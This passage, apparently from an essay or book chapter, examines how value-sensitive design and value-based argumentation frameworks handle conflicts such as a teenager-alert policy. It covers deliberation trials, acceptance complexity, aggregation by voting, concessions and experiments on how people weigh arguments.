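In *Value Deliberation*, Pigmans (2020) tested a procedure for such discussions in the Netherlands. She wanted participants to understand each other but did not require them to agree.

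1. The group lists possible solutions to a problem, with arguments for and against each.
2. Each participant ranks the solutions in secret.
3. The participants write down the values they consider relevant to each solution, and explain why these matter to them.
4. They rank the solutions again and discuss what has changed.

The first two trials concerned water policy. Six people at a research institute discussed sinking land, and ten at a regional water authority discussed medicines in the water system. At the institute everyone's ranking changed, but the group's overall order stayed the same. At the water authority nine people ranked six solutions twice. Eight changed their rankings and six chose a new favourite, and the number who ranked one particular solution first fell from seven to one. One participant had first judged the solutions as an employee of the authority and then thought about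 society. The group's rankings also became less similar. Most participants in both trials reported new insights, but they were all talking with colleagues, who presumably trusted each other more than the parties to a public dispute would.

A larger test took place in July 2017 at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam, which the city organised after terrorist attacks in France. Residents discussed subjects such as radicalisation, education and social media. Pigmans obtained complete data from 61 groups of three to nine people. She measured agreement between the rankings in each group on a scale from –1 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. Average agreement barely rose, from 0.61 before the discussion of values to 0.63 afterwards.

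Yet 72 per cent of the 380 people who completed a survey said they understood other perspectives better, and nobody said they understood them less. People reported better understanding more often in groups whose rankings had moved apart (about 80 per cent) than in groups whose rankings had moved closer together (about 64 per cent).

This is encouraging for anyone who wants disagreement to stay visible, but the evidence is limited. The survey answers were self-reported at the end of the event, and many participants did not complete it. Every group also used the same procedure, so nobody can tell whether an ordinary conversation would have worked as well as discussing values.

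### Which values should win, and who decides

Some critics object that value-sensitive design has no normative basis, meaning that it provides no standard for deciding which values should prevail. Others object that it treats too many values as universal. Van de Poel replies that designers have to work amid moral disagreement and uncertainty, so the method should not depend on a single moral theory.

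That is a good reason not to adopt a theory such as utilitarianism before talking to anyone. But without a standard, the result may depend on who takes part and how well they argue. Van de Poel partly addresses this by distinguishing what people value from what they have reason to value. Some people think it important to treat other races or genders differently, for example, but designers should not build discrimination into a system because of that. He wants stakeholders to examine such claims together and to consider moral values that none of them has mentioned, though somebody still has to judge which reasons are good enough.

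Friedman and colleagues describe a project that made some progress towards a standard. UrbanSim is a program that simulates how a city might grow under different policies. Its designers openly committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy. They left other values, such as affordable housing and property rights, to the users, who can choose the measures that matter to them, such as how much farmland would be built over each year. The designers of an alert system could make the same three commitments, but they couldn't leave every other value to the users, because a company must either contact the girl's parents or not, whereas a simulation can show results for everybody's values at once.

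Unequal power is a harder problem. Van de Poel acknowledges that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people or future generations. The negotiators might all accept a morally unacceptable design. Pigmans tried to prevent domination by giving every participant a turn to speak, keeping the rankings secret and training people to lead the discussions. She also expected participants to be on a more equal footing when discussing values than when discussing interests, because few people are used to discussing their values. This is plausible for neighbours, but perhaps less so for a group that includes a lawyer or a medical ethicist.

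These safeguards protect only the people who take part. They do not determine whom the organisers invite or whether a company has to follow the result. A teenager with a violent father may be unable to get his permission to attend a workshop on parental alerts, although she has more to lose from a bad policy than most participants.

There is also little evidence from finished systems. Van de Poel writes that there are few good examples of projects that followed the approach from start to finish for several values and then evaluated it systematically. He adds that there is still no good method for checking whether a finished design embodies the values its designers intended.

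### A record that users can contest

Even a fair design process reflects only the people who took part and the values they held at the time. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues note in *Value Change and Technological Design* that design methods tend to treat values as fixed, although sustainability was not always a relevant value in energy technology. New products can also change what a value means. Van de Poel notes that people felt Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, invaded their privacy even when the wearer was not recording. Later users therefore need a way to reopen old decisions.

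Formal argumentation can help by preserving the reasons for each decision. Suppose a design team records three arguments:

- E: Email the parents at once, because they can reach her soonest.
- K: Ask for her consent first, because she spoke in confidence.
- T: Do not ask first, because asking wastes time when the danger is acute.

E and K attack each other, and T attacks K. Nothing attacks T, so the grounded extension is {E, T}. The team chooses the email and records who made each argument and on what evidence. A year later a user adds a fourth argument, V, that her father is violent and would not help. V attacks E, so the grounded extension becomes {T, V}, which supports neither the email nor the request for consent. This removes the old requirement without replacing it, but the team can see from the record that a replacement must bring help quickly without going through her father.

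Two position papers from 2026 propose systems that could support this kind of challenge. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which a language model generates arguments and the relations between them, and a separate program with fixed rules works out which arguments to accept. Each argument links to the passage it came from. When a user adds or changes an argument, the program recalculates the whole graph of arguments. For example, if a doctor adds that a patient should not take a certain drug because of another condition, the system may stop recommending the drug.

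In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) build on *evaluative AI*, which presents the evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of recommending one. They cite studies in which people who received a single recommendation with an explanation relied on it too much or dismissed it without much thought. They propose a graph of supporting and attacking arguments with numerical weights, as in gradual argumentation. In a simplified medical example, every argument starts at 0.5. Antiviral drugs and antibiotics both end at 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways ends at 0.31. The doctor can question the evidence, change the weights or add another hypothesis, and has to make the final choice.

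Both papers propose research and give no evidence that people would make better decisions with such a system. Vasileiou and colleagues want researchers to test whether inspecting and correcting the arguments takes longer than working without the system. Yin and colleagues do not know whether existing formulas would keep a ranking stable when someone changes the weights slightly.

Their medical examples are also mainly about facts, so a doctor who adds the patient's other condition is correcting a mistake. In a value conflict, the girl could raise the weight on privacy until her preferred option won, and her parents could do the same with safety. The graph would show exactly where they differed, but the company would still have to choose whose weights to use. It should therefore decide in advance who may change what. A girl's report that her father is violent could immediately change how the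 company treats her own account, while a challenge to the ranking of safety and privacy for all teenagers should go back to the stakeholders.

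## How to tell whether a compromise exists, and what to do when none does

Stakeholders who reopen an alert policy may not need to bargain over it, because they may rank safety and privacy differently and still accept the same policy. A computer can sometimes find this out before anyone votes or makes a concession. But the question of whether a compromise exists has several versions, and each needs a different test.

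| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Is an option acceptable under every possible ranking of the values? | Objective acceptance |
| Is it acceptable under every ranking that the parties actually hold? | Work out what each party accepts, and compare |
| Is it acceptable under some ranking that they could all adopt? | Subjective acceptance, restricted to rankings they would consider |
| Would it become acceptable if somebody gave ground? | Count the changes to that party's ranking |

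*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) gives an example small enough that we can answer all four questions. Its six arguments concern a city development project. Arguments a and b are about sustainability, c and d about the economy, and e and f about traffic. Argument a attacks d and e, b attacks a, c attacks d, d attacks b, and f attacks c.

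| Ranking, highest first | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|
| Sustainability, economy, traffic | b, c, e, f |
| Economy, sustainability, traffic | b, c, e, f |
| Economy, traffic, sustainability | b, c, e, f |
| Sustainability, traffic, economy | b, d, e, f |
| Traffic, sustainability, economy | b, d, e, f |
| Traffic, economy, sustainability | a, d, e, f |

Only e and f are acceptable under every ranking. Suppose the city council has two members. One puts sustainability first and traffic last, and the other puts the economy first and sustainability last. Both also accept b and c, so they agree on more than the test of objective acceptance shows. A third member, who ranks traffic first, then the economy, then sustainability, rejects b and c and accepts a and d. The council could adopt a only if everyone switched to her ranking, because a is acceptable under no other. It would be easier for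 her to move the economy above traffic, and she would then accept exactly what the other two accept.

### How long the tests take

Finding the accepted arguments under a single ranking of values takes time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments promoting the same value. Comparing three people's rankings therefore takes three quick runs, regardless of the number of values.

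The tests that range over all rankings are much harder. Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, proved that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete. One can prove that an argument is subjectively acceptable by naming a ranking under which it succeeds, and a computer can check this quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds such a ranking quickly in every case. Deciding objective acceptance is coNP-complete. A single ranking under which the argument fails shows that not everyone would accept it, but if no such ranking exists, there may be no short proof of that.

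Suppose a computer simply tries every ranking and gets through a million of them per second.

| Values | Rankings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 4 seconds |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77,000 years |
| 40 | 8 × 10⁴⁷ | about 10³⁴ years |

Trying every ranking of ten values is practical for a graph of moderate size, although Kim and colleagues call it impractical. Dunne, in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, objects to the method from about fifteen values upwards. The insulin dispute has two values and Altman's policy for teenagers has three, so many practical cases are well below that number. But a designer who keeps splitting values, for example by separating critical safety risks from minor ones, could reach fifteen.

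Many rankings differ only in ways that can't affect the argument in question, and Dunne uses this to reduce the number of cases to check. He draws a graph of the values, with an arrow from privacy to safety, for instance, if some privacy argument attacks some safety argument. In one example with six values, A to F, arguments for A, C and F attack arguments for E, arguments for B attack those for A, and arguments for D attack those for B. On the branch that runs from D through B and A to E, only the place where an attack first fails, counting back from E, matters, because nothing beyond that point can affect E. This branch therefore has four cases, and the branches from C and F have two each, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases instead of 720 rankings.

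If the graph of values is a single chain, the number of values hardly matters. Both acceptance questions are also quick to answer if every attack is mutual. Kim and colleagues show that the same is true if at most two arguments share any value and the arguments fall into two groups with no attacks inside either group. They also found fast methods for graphs that stay close to a tree after linking all the arguments that share a value. Dunne reports that the problem stays NP-complete even when the attacks alone form a tree. For graphs outside these classes, Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* translates subjective acceptance into a logical formula, so that one can use existing, highly tuned solvers.

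Dunne and Bench-Capon argue that their results don't count against value-based argumentation, because even a legal case or political decision that involves many values involves few audiences, and one can check each of them. This is a good answer for a lawsuit, but less good for a company that doesn't know how its millions of users rank the values. Such a company has reason to ask what would be acceptable under any ranking.

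They also suggest a way to discover rankings without asking for them. Someone who accepts two arguments although one attacks the other must rank the value of the attacked argument higher. Their study *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains* indicates that a computer can efficiently find a ranking under which a given set of arguments is the whole extension, if there is one. So parties who have drafted a complete package can quickly check whether any ranking supports it, even when it would be hard to check this for a single clause.

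### Pairs of values that decide the outcome

In the city example, c is acceptable if the economy ranks above traffic and unacceptable otherwise, wherever sustainability ranks. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordered pair of values *critical* for an argument if the argument is acceptable under some ranking with the pair in that order and under no ranking with the pair reversed. Economy over traffic is critical for c, and traffic over economy is critical for d. Argument b fails under only one of the six rankings, so it is acceptable under some ranking whichever way any two values are ordered, and it has no critical pair.

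Council members who disagree about c could therefore leave sustainability aside and discuss only the economy and traffic. Finding critical pairs is harder in general than either acceptance problem because it combines the two, requiring a ranking that works in one direction and a proof that none works in the other. Dunne and Bench-Capon conclude that identifying such points of disagreement is probably not worth the effort. That seems right for twenty values, but with three or four one can read the critical pairs off a table like the one above, which could save a group a long discussion of the wrong subject.

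### Whether different rankings explain the disagreement

These tests assume that the parties share one graph. If each party reports which arguments it thinks defeat which, their graphs may differ, and different rankings may not be the reason. Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, call a set of such graphs *rationalisable* if they could all have come from the same attacks and the same assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ranking for each party. Sadowski and Chudziak asked a similar question about the contexts of a single policy.

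A ranking can cancel an attack but can't create one. One can therefore assume that an attack exists if at least one party reports it as a defeat, and give every argument its own value. Then one checks each party separately:

1. List the attacks that the party ignores. For each of them, the party must rank the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.
2. Check that these preferences do not run in a circle.
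3. Check that they do not also cancel a defeat that the party reported.

Two parties consider three arguments, A, B and C. The first reports that A defeats B, B defeats C and A defeats C. The second agrees, except that it ignores A's attack on C, so it must rank C's value above A's. It can leave B's value unranked, which preserves both defeats it reported, so the pair of graphs passes.

It would fail if everybody had to rank all the values, because the second party would then have to rank B's value. If they placed it above A's, A would no longer defeat B. If they placed it anywhere else, it would be below C's, and B would no longer defeat C. As in Sadowski and Chudziak's test, the result depends on whether people may leave values unranked.

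Some pairs of graphs fail under any assumptions of this kind. Suppose one party reports that A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A, while the other reports no defeats. To ignore all three attacks, the second party would have to rank B's value above A's, C's above B's, and A's above C's, which is circular.

In a shorter version of the paper, Airiau and colleagues say that a failure points to a deeper disagreement. The parties may associate the arguments with different values or interpret the arguments differently, or a ranking may be the wrong model of their preferences. For example, suppose one argument is for emailing parents, another for having a counsellor phone the girl, and a third for telling nobody. Someone who reports no defeats among them may believe that the company can offer all three options and let each family choose. That person disputes that the options exclude each other,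 so a vote on values would not address the disagreement.

Passing the test proves less than failing it. Suppose one argument against emailing the parents is that the father is violent. A father who denies being violent would report that this argument defeats nothing, and so would someone who believed he was violent but ranked parents' authority above safety. The test can't distinguish a factual disagreement from a difference in values unless somebody fixes in advance which value each argument promotes. The test still runs quickly with that restriction, but it becomes NP-complete if one caps the number of values at three or any higher number and lets the parties know of different arguments.

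### Keeping only what everyone accepts

When parties reason from different graphs, a simple way to look for common ground is to list the arguments each of them accepts and keep those on every list. Wallner and colleagues define collective acceptance in this way for their version of ASPIC+, in which each agent's values filter the premises it will use. One of their examples, with content added to the letters, shows how little may remain. Ann and Bob consider four premises:

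- a: The girl's parents have validly consented to alerts.
- b: The girl has validly consented to alerts.
- c: Nobody has validly consented to alerts.
- d: The alerts are legitimate.

Arguments a and b each rule out c, and c rules out d. Ann thinks parents can't consent on behalf of a sixteen-year-old, so she drops a and keeps b. Bob thinks a sixteen-year-old can't consent for herself, so he drops b and keeps a. Both reject c, and the only argument they both accept is d, the bare claim that the alerts are legitimate.

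This common ground is fragile. If a critic says that nobody validly consented, Ann and Bob can each answer, but they share no answer, and each considers the other's false. In Dung's terms, the set {d} is not admissible, because it does not defend its only member. Wallner and colleagues proved that a set built in this way never contains a conflict but may be unable to defend itself.

The method can also miss agreement. Ann and Bob both conclude that somebody validly consented, but by different arguments, so the conclusion is on neither shared list. If two people support a counsellor's phone call for different reasons, they may share no arguments. People looking for a policy should therefore compare the actions they accept as well as their arguments. They should also check that the shared items are about the decision. Every argument that nobody attacks is objectively acceptable, as Atkinson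 and Bench-Capon point out, so a long list of common ground may consist of things that were never in dispute.

### Voting on rankings or merging the graphs

If no option is acceptable to everyone, the group can combine its members' views. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares two ways to do this. In the first, the members vote on how to rank the values and apply the winning ranking to the shared graph. In the second, each member works out which attacks succeed, and the group votes on each attack. The main example is a proposed ban on diesel cars.

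| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Ban diesel cars from the city centre. | environment | – |
| B: Artisans can't afford to replace their vehicles. | fairness | A |
| C: The city can subsidise artisans. | fairness | B |
| D: Electric cars need too many new charging stations. | infrastructure | A |
| E: The city can build them. | infrastructure | D |
| F: The city can't afford any extra spending. | economy | C, E, G |
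| G: Health and climate justify the spending. | environment | F |

Three experts rank the four values. Lisowski and colleagues combine the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives a value three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each ranking to the graph.

| | Ranking, highest first | Ban accepted? |
|---|---|---|
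| Expert 1 | economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | no |
| Expert 2 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | yes |
| Expert 3 | fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | yes |
| Borda | economy (7), fairness (5), environment (4), infrastructure (2) | no |

A majority vote on each attack produces the same graph as the Borda ranking, so both methods lead to rejecting the ban. Yet two of the three experts would accept it. Expert 2 accepts it because they rank the environment above fairness to artisans. Expert 3 puts fairness first but thinks that subsidies solve the artisans' problem. The combined ranking puts fairness above the environment, as Experts 1 and 3 do, and the economy above fairness, as Experts 1 and 2 do. The artisans' objection then stands and the subsidies are unaffordable, a position that only Expert 1 holds. A group that uses either method should therefore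 also ask its members which option they accept, and explain any difference from the method's result.

Merging the graphs can also produce a result that no ranking could justify. Suppose the argument for emailing the girl's parents promotes safety, the argument for telling nobody promotes privacy, and the argument for having a counsellor phone her promotes trust. Each argument attacks the other two. A parent ranks safety first, then privacy, then trust. A privacy advocate ranks privacy first, then trust, then safety, and a clinician ranks trust first, then safety, then privacy. Two of the three people put safety above privacy, two put privacy above trust, and two put trust above safety, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

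| Keep an attack if upheld by | Attacks that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| at least one person | all six | Three rival extensions, one for each option |
| at least two people | a cycle of three | Only the empty extension |
| all three people | none | All three options accepted at once |

None of these merged graphs could come from a complete ranking of the three values. Lisowski and colleagues prove that no such threshold always avoids this problem. They use Arrow's theorem, which also limits how engineers can combine values, to show that the problem extends to other merging rules. Any rule that keeps every attack all members uphold, judges each attack separately, and always returns a graph that some ranking could produce must copy the graph of one fixed member.

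Voting on rankings always produces a ranking, so it avoids incoherent results, but it doesn't resolve the circular ordering of safety, privacy and trust. The Borda rule gives each of them three points, so whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule decides whether the company emails the parents.

The outcome can also depend on values that play no part in the dispute. Suppose five people vote on safety, privacy and low cost, and the only arguments are S, for telling the parents, and P, for telling nobody. Three people rank safety first, privacy second and cost last. If the other two rank privacy first, safety second and cost last, safety beats privacy by 8 points to 7. If they rank cost second and safety last instead, privacy wins by 7 to 6, even though their views on S and P and their graphs of defeats are the same. Privacy's supporters could exploit this by pretending to rank cost above safety.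 By Arrow's theorem, every reasonable voting rule for three or more values can let an unrelated value affect the outcome in this way.

Lisowski and colleagues also propose a hybrid method for groups whose members would rather not reveal their values. It derives rankings from the graphs the members submit and then combines those rankings. For a company's alert policy, voting on rankings is probably the better choice if the graphs are rationalisable, because the company needs an order of values it can apply to cases nobody has discussed. If the graphs are not rationalisable, Airiau and colleagues say that combining the rankings does not make sense, and the group should first find out what it disagrees about.

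### Giving ground

Voting lets some members overrule others, so two parties who must both agree need another method. Black and Atkinson sketch one in *Agreeing what to do* for agents that have reached an impasse. In their example, one agent ranks three values v₁, v₂, v₃ and the other ranks them v₃, v₂, v₁. Each might be willing to swap its two highest values if that led to an agreement.

Suppose the values are safety, trust and privacy. The agent that puts safety first accepts only the email to the parents, and the one that puts privacy first accepts only silence. Both know that a phone call from a counsellor would preserve the girl's trust, but would be slower than an email and would reveal her secret to the counsellor.

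| | Before the swap | Accepts | After the swap | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | safety, trust, privacy | email | trust, safety, privacy | phone call |
| Agent 2 | privacy, trust, safety | silence | trust, privacy, safety | phone call |

Before the swap, Agent 1 considers the argument for the call defeated by the objection that the call is slow, and Agent 2 considers it defeated by the objection about secrecy. After the swap, trust outranks both objections, so both agents accept the call.

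The method requires a value that both parties can move up in their rankings and an option that promotes it. If safety and privacy were the only values and both agents swapped their order, they would still disagree, with Agent 1 now arguing for silence and Agent 2 for the email. If only one agent swapped them, it would be giving in to the other.

A swap is also a larger concession than it looks. A parent who agrees to rank trust above safety concedes something in every case where the two conflict, though she may have meant to do so only for this policy. It would be safer to record that she accepts the phone call in these cases and leave her general ranking unchanged.

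Parties who are considering a concession would like to know how small it can be. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, in *Robustness in Single-Audience Value-based Abstract Argumentation*, count how many preferences one can add to or delete from a ranking before an argument gains or loses acceptance. They designed this measure to test whether an analyst's guess about an audience is reliable, but it can also give the price of a concession. Their example concerns a donation to a poor man called John:

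- a: We should give him money, because his family is poor. (generosity)
- b: We should not, because he has made no effort to find work. (fairness)
- c: We can't assume that his family is poor, because he would not let us check its income. (accountability)

Arguments a and b attack each other, and c attacks a. Someone who ranks generosity above both other values accepts the donation. If she stops ranking it above fairness, a and b defeat each other and she has a dilemma. If she instead stops ranking it above accountability, c defeats a, and she accepts b. Her opponent can therefore win by getting this one small concession from her, and she doesn't have to admit that fairness matters as much as generosity. In a larger version with ten more arguments and a different ranking, overturning the acceptance of c takes two changes, and overturning the acceptance of b takes 23.

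Counting the changes is hard in the worst case, but it is manageable for several of the standard ways of accepting arguments when there are few values. Fazzinga and colleagues deal with one audience at a time and leave several audiences to future work. Their method can therefore show how many changes a concession would require of each party, but not how to divide the concessions between them. It also treats all changes as equally difficult, although many parents would find it easier to reconsider the order of cost and convenience than to put anything above their child's safety.

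The parties can negotiate how to divide the concessions. In ordinary bargaining, software agents exchange offers and refusals, but in *argumentation-based negotiation* they also give reasons, which can change what the other side offers or wants. If a privacy advocate rejects a policy of emailing parents without giving a reason, the company has to guess what to offer next. If she explains that many families share an inbox, the company can offer to phone one parent instead. If she then objects that this parent may be violent, it can let the girl choose in advance which adult to contact. Negotiators can also trade across issues. For example, the advocate might accept alerts in cases of acute danger if the company promises to delete the reviewers' notes after a month. Both sides gain if each cares more about what it receives than about what it gives up.

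Negotiators have reasons to exaggerate their objections and to hide how much they would concede. They may also use threats, such as a newspaper campaign against the company, and a threat can produce a concession without giving anyone a reason to think the policy is better. Black and Atkinson suggest discussing concessions within a deliberation, in which the agents do not mislead each other. This limits the problem when one designer controls both software agents, but not when a company negotiates with its critics.

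### Does voting make the arguing redundant?

Even if a group will settle a value conflict by a vote, the arguments still matter, because a new fact can change which option the group's values support. Suppose that in the diesel example the combined ranking of economy, fairness, environment and infrastructure stays the same, but somebody shows that the city has a large surplus, which refutes F. The subsidies for artisans are then affordable, so C defeats B, and environment outranks infrastructure, the value behind D. The ranking that led to rejecting the ban now leads to accepting it, and a group that had voted only on values would have had no way to notice the change.

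Arguing can also reduce what a group has to vote on. The council members who disagree about c need to vote only between the economy and traffic, and those who agree on an action don't need to vote at all. Voting directly on the options avoids the odd result in which the method rejects a ban that two of three experts favour, but members still need the arguments to work out which option they favour.

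The objection does succeed once nobody has anything new to say. Suppose three people rank safety above privacy, two rank privacy above safety, and S and P are the only arguments left. The majority then decides, and further discussion only delays the alert, although the vote doesn't show that the minority was wrong.

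## Whether people and language models weigh arguments as the formal models do

A computer may calculate that an option is acceptable under every ranking of safety and privacy, yet the people concerned may still reject it. The computer applies rules about when one argument defeats another, and people may not reason by those rules. Bench-Capon argues that argument in value conflicts serves to persuade people rather than to prove anyone wrong. If the people affected by an alert policy would never weigh arguments as the computer does, its result is unlikely to persuade them.

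A rule for weighing arguments may be good even if people don't usually follow it. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021), in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, point out that people are generally poor at reasoning about probabilities, yet nobody thinks this refutes probability theory. They see Dung's framework as a theory of the logical status of arguments, so an experiment on what persuades people can't refute it either. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, give more weight to experiments. Researchers usually defend a rule with an example where it gives a sensible answer, and a critic can often find another example with the same structure where the answer looks wrong. If the rules rest on intuition, it makes sense to collect the intuitions of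 more people under controlled conditions.

Prakken has proposed a middle position in which rules may demand more than people usually manage, but should use concepts that come naturally to them and not be too hard to follow. This seems right for value conflicts, where the comparison with probability is limited. People can check a probability by counting how often the event happens, but they can't settle whether privacy should give way to safety that way. What people accept after careful thought is therefore better evidence for a rule about values than for one about probabilities.

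### Experiments on Dung's rules

Under Dung's rules, an argument becomes acceptable again once something defeats its attacker. Rahwan and colleagues tested this on 20 people in Dubai with six short stories. In one, the first argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. The second replies that the battery works because someone changed it today, and the third that nobody changed it, because the garage was closed. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence in the first conclusion was 5.9 at the start, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence. The defence restored nearly two thirds of the lost confidence, whereas Dung's rules treat the first argument as fully acceptable before the attack and after the defence.

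Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the experiment with more people and got a similar result. Average confidence was 5.61 before the attack and 5.21 after the defence. They also tested the idea that hearing one objection makes people think of others, in which case showing all three arguments at once might have prevented the loss of confidence. Average confidence was 5.12 when they did this. Telling people the general rules in advance, such as that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed, raised confidence at both stages, but the gap between them remained.

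Another explanation is that some people had a different graph in mind. "The battery is not working" and "the battery is working" contradict each other, so a reader may think each attacks the other, even though the experimenter intended an attack in only one direction. Dung's rules then no longer guarantee that the first argument is acceptable, and a participant who doubted it may have followed them perfectly. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, favour probabilistic models partly because people see the relations between arguments differently than researchers intended.

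Because the recovery was incomplete, Rahwan and colleagues suggest that software that argues with people may do better to avoid revealing an objection, even one it can answer. That advice is sensible for a program designed to win arguments, but a program that helps parents and teenagers choose an alert policy should reveal objections, since they need to hear them. A finding about persuasion therefore can't simply become a rule for good argument.

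In a second study, Rahwan and colleagues compared two of Dung's ways of accepting arguments, grounded and preferred semantics. The first argument was that Cody can't escape by flying, because he does not fly. The second was that he is a bird and therefore flies. Two more arguments, that Cody is a rabbit and that he is a cat, attacked the second argument and each other. The grounded extension is empty, but both preferred extensions contain the first argument. Among 47 people, confidence in the first argument recovered about as well as when a single argument defended it, which favours preferred semantics. Value conflicts can have this structure too, when two opposed parties reject the same third proposal.

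The results for larger graphs were less clear. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, asked 61 students to imagine searching for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. Each argument reported where an islander said the treasure was, and often that another islander was untrustworthy. The students saw the arguments in words and as a graph. They marked each one as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed it in small groups and then gave a final answer. The study used 12 graphs with 60 arguments in all, and each student saw half of the graphs.

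Grounded semantics predicted 75.0 per cent of the final answers, preferred semantics 68.4 per cent, and a rule called CF2 75.5 per cent. Guessing would get a third right. CF2 differs from the other two when arguments form a cycle of odd length. Suppose that three islanders each accuse the next of lying, in a circle, and all three accuse a fourth. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all four undecided. CF2 allows three outcomes, each with a different one of the three as honest, and rejects the fourth because an honest islander accuses him in every outcome.

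Grounded semantics may have succeeded in large part because it is cautious. It left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" whenever in doubt would match it most of the time. Of the 49 students whose answers were mostly coherent, 22 answered exactly or nearly as grounded semantics predicts. For the other 27, CF2 predicted 79.8 per cent of the answers and grounded semantics 73.1 per cent. The instructions also used a worked example to teach every student that two arguments that attack each other should both count as undecided. The experiment therefore can't show what untrained people do with a simple dilemma like the one between S, the argument for telling the girl's parents, and P, the argument for keeping her secret.

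### Testing value rankings on people

In *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, Bodanza and Freidin (2023) report what they believe are the first experiments on whether people follow the rules of a VAF. They recruited 64, 62, 56 and 74 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, for four experiments. None of the students had training in logic or argumentation theory.

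The first two experiments used the insulin case, with a diabetic called Martina in place of Hal. The students read four arguments:

- A: Martina may use Carla's insulin, because her life depends on it.
- B: She may not, because that infringes Carla's property.
- C: She may if she replaces the insulin afterwards.
- D: She need not replace it, because she may save her life even if she is too poor to pay.

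In the graph from Bench-Capon's 2003 paper, D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. A and D promote life, and B and C promote property. The audience should accept both A and D whichever value it ranks first. In the first experiment, 59 per cent of the students accepted A, but about 1 per cent accepted D.

Part of the problem was that the students did not link the arguments to the same values as Bench-Capon did. Nearly all of them linked B to property, but only one of the 64 linked C to property alone, and many linked it to life or to both values. Some also brought in arguments of their own. When the second experiment invited missing arguments, 19 of the 62 students responded, and 11 of their comments counted against D. Several students raised the danger to Carla, as Bench-Capon had in other versions of the case.

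To test the model more fairly, Bodanza and Freidin also applied its rules to each student's own account of the defeats and values. They compared its predictions with those of plain Dung frameworks and of a much simpler rule, under which people accept the arguments that promote their preferred value and ignore all attacks. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Experiment | VAF | Dung's framework | Preferred value only |
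|---|---|---|---|
| 1: insulin, students compared the values directly | 69.6 | 66.4 | 71.9 |
| 2: insulin, students scored each value out of 10 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 62.9 |
| 3: illegal evidence | 49.1 | 44.6 | 59.8 |

The differences in the first experiment were too small to mean much, and VAFs did better than the simple rule in the second. The third experiment is more informative because its graph was easier to read. Argument A was that the court should convict X because the evidence shows he committed the crime. Argument B was that someone obtained this evidence illegally, so the court can't use it. Most students agreed that B attacks A, that A promotes evidence and that B promotes legality.

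Nothing attacks B, so it is objectively acceptable in a VAF. Someone who ranks evidence above legality should accept both arguments, and everyone else should accept only B. But 45 per cent of the students chose A alone as the winner, 27 per cent chose B alone and 14 per cent chose both. Of the nine students who agreed about the values and preferred evidence, eight chose A alone.

These eight may not count against VAFs. The question was which argument *wins*, and Bench-Capon and colleagues hold that an audience should act only on accepted arguments whose attacks succeed. For someone who prefers evidence, B's attack on A fails, so she should act on A alone. The students who ranked the two values equally are clearer evidence against VAFs. For them B defeats A, but nine of the 14 who chose a single argument chose A.

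In the fourth experiment, the students judged two versions of a three-argument case that differed only in whether the first argument was for acquittal or conviction. In both versions, the last argument was that part of the evidence was illegal, and no other argument attacked it. VAFs predict that everyone accepts this argument, but fewer than four in ten students did. About a fifth of the students also changed how they ranked evidence and legality between the two versions. The changes tended to help the accused, although the sample was too small to confirm the pattern. If a ranking depends on whom it benefits, a company that asks people to rank safety and privacy in the abstract may get a different answer than if it asked about their own child.

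Bodanza and Freidin conclude that VAFs describe people poorly but can still model an ideal audience that sets aside its biases and any unstated arguments. That conclusion is reasonable, although the evidence comes from students in one city and only a few scenarios. The students mostly accepted arguments that promoted their own values, which weakens the hope that people with opposed values will accept an argument because it survives every ranking of values. Such an objectively acceptable argument is still a good candidate to put to a group, but the group may reject it. In the first experiment, some students also accepted a conclusion while rejecting an argument for it, so a group may find it easier to agree on an action than on the reasons for it.

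### Finding the values behind an argument

Building a VAF also requires knowing which value each argument promotes. People rarely name their values, so researchers have built datasets of arguments with value labels, including those for ValueEval, a 2023 competition between programs that identify such values. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Its program gives a language model the argument, the topic, definitions of the values and similar examples that people have labelled. The table compares this program with three simpler methods on arguments labelled by people.

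| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, an older statistical classifier | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| BERT, an early language model | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| The new program | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

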